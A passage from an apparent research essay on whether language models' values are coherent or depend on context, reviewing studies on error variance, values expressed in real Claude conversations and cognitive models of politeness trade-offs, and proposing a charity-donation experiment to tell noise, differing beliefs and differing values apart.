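*Noise.* *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure how much of a model's error is inconsistent. It divides error into two parts:

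$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to pick different answers on different occasions. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, while a high-variance model's failures would be more like industrial accidents. The study calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It found that, in an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

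This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because a model's variance can fall while making up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a large model has 1 of each. Variance makes up 20 per cent of the small model's error and 50 per cent of the large model's, even though the large model's answers vary less.

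Values that depend on context show up as variance only when the researcher pools answers from different contexts. The robot with two shards always picks job A in the kitchen and job B in the hallway. A researcher who repeats the question in one room will find no variance, while one who pools both rooms will find a lot and may conclude that the robot has no goals, even though its choices are completely predictable. Trhlik and colleagues found effects with some of this regularity. For example, compared with their averages, all five models leaned further towards countries of the Global South in the video script and further towards the Global North in the neutral condition.

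Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) used a language model to label the values Claude expressed in about 300,000 real conversations, instead of in answers to test questions, producing more than 3,000 labels. Many of the values depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. Such differences could come from one value applied to different facts.

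One would expect these differences from a single, stable character. A doctor talks about hygiene in the operating theatre and about patience with a frightened child, and concern for her patients explains both. The study usefully records how much a model's expressed values vary, but people asked Claude different questions in different conversations, so the context and the options changed together.

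To show that a model's values differ between contexts, a researcher has to estimate what the model believes separately from how much it cares about different things. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao et al., 2025) shows how to do this for polite speech. In one story, a baker asks an expert about a cake that the expert privately rates one star out of five. The model picks what the expert would say from options such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The researchers separately ask the model whether each description is true of a one-star cake.

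The answers to the separate question show how the model interprets the words. Given those meanings, the researchers can infer from the model's choices how much weight it gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to be a certain sort of speaker. When they told models to be informative or to be kind, the weights moved in the expected direction. The weights changed within one kind of situation, but a model whose only value was following instructions would show the same change.

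Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights through the post-training of eight small models, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of human or artificial feedback and two training algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model appeared to influence the final weights more than the feedback or the algorithm did. This is suggestive at best, because the study had only two of each, but it agrees with the other evidence that the same training signal can leave different models with different values.

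### An experiment that could separate them

None of these studies changed the context while holding both the options and the model's beliefs fixed. An experiment could do so by giving a model a real decision unrelated to the text it is writing. For example, a model writing a school essay or a Reddit post might also have to use a tool to send a donation to one of two charities. The readers would never learn about the donation, so their tastes should be irrelevant. Both prompts would state exactly what each charity would do with the money.

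The researchers would need many wordings of each prompt to measure noise. Suppose they use a new wording in each run, and the model picks the first charity in 80 of 100 runs while writing the essay and in 40 of 100 while writing the post. Chance would rarely produce a gap of even 15 percentage points, so noise can't explain a 40-point gap.

Researchers would then ask the model, in each context, what it expects each charity to achieve and what it thinks the user wants. If the answers differ, they could add the missing information to both prompts and repeat the test. If the gap between contexts closes, it came from differences in the model's beliefs. If the answers now match but the gap stays at about 40 points, the model is probably weighing the same consequences differently in each context.

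A further test would let the model commit, while writing the essay, to the choice it will make later while writing the post. Committing would cost a small part of the donation.

| Explanation | New wordings in one context | Same facts in both contexts | Chance to fix the later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Choices vary as much as they do between contexts | No clear effect | No regular pattern |
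| One value, different facts | Choices mostly agree | The gap closes | Leaves it open |
| Different values | Choices mostly agree | The gap remains | Pays to fix it |

The last column is useful because the researchers can never be sure they have listed every relevant fact. A model that expects to apply the same values to better information later has no reason to accept a loss in order to restrict its later choices, whereas the robot with two shards did. The test only works if the model can predict that it will choose differently in the other context, so the researchers may have to show it a record of its earlier choices.
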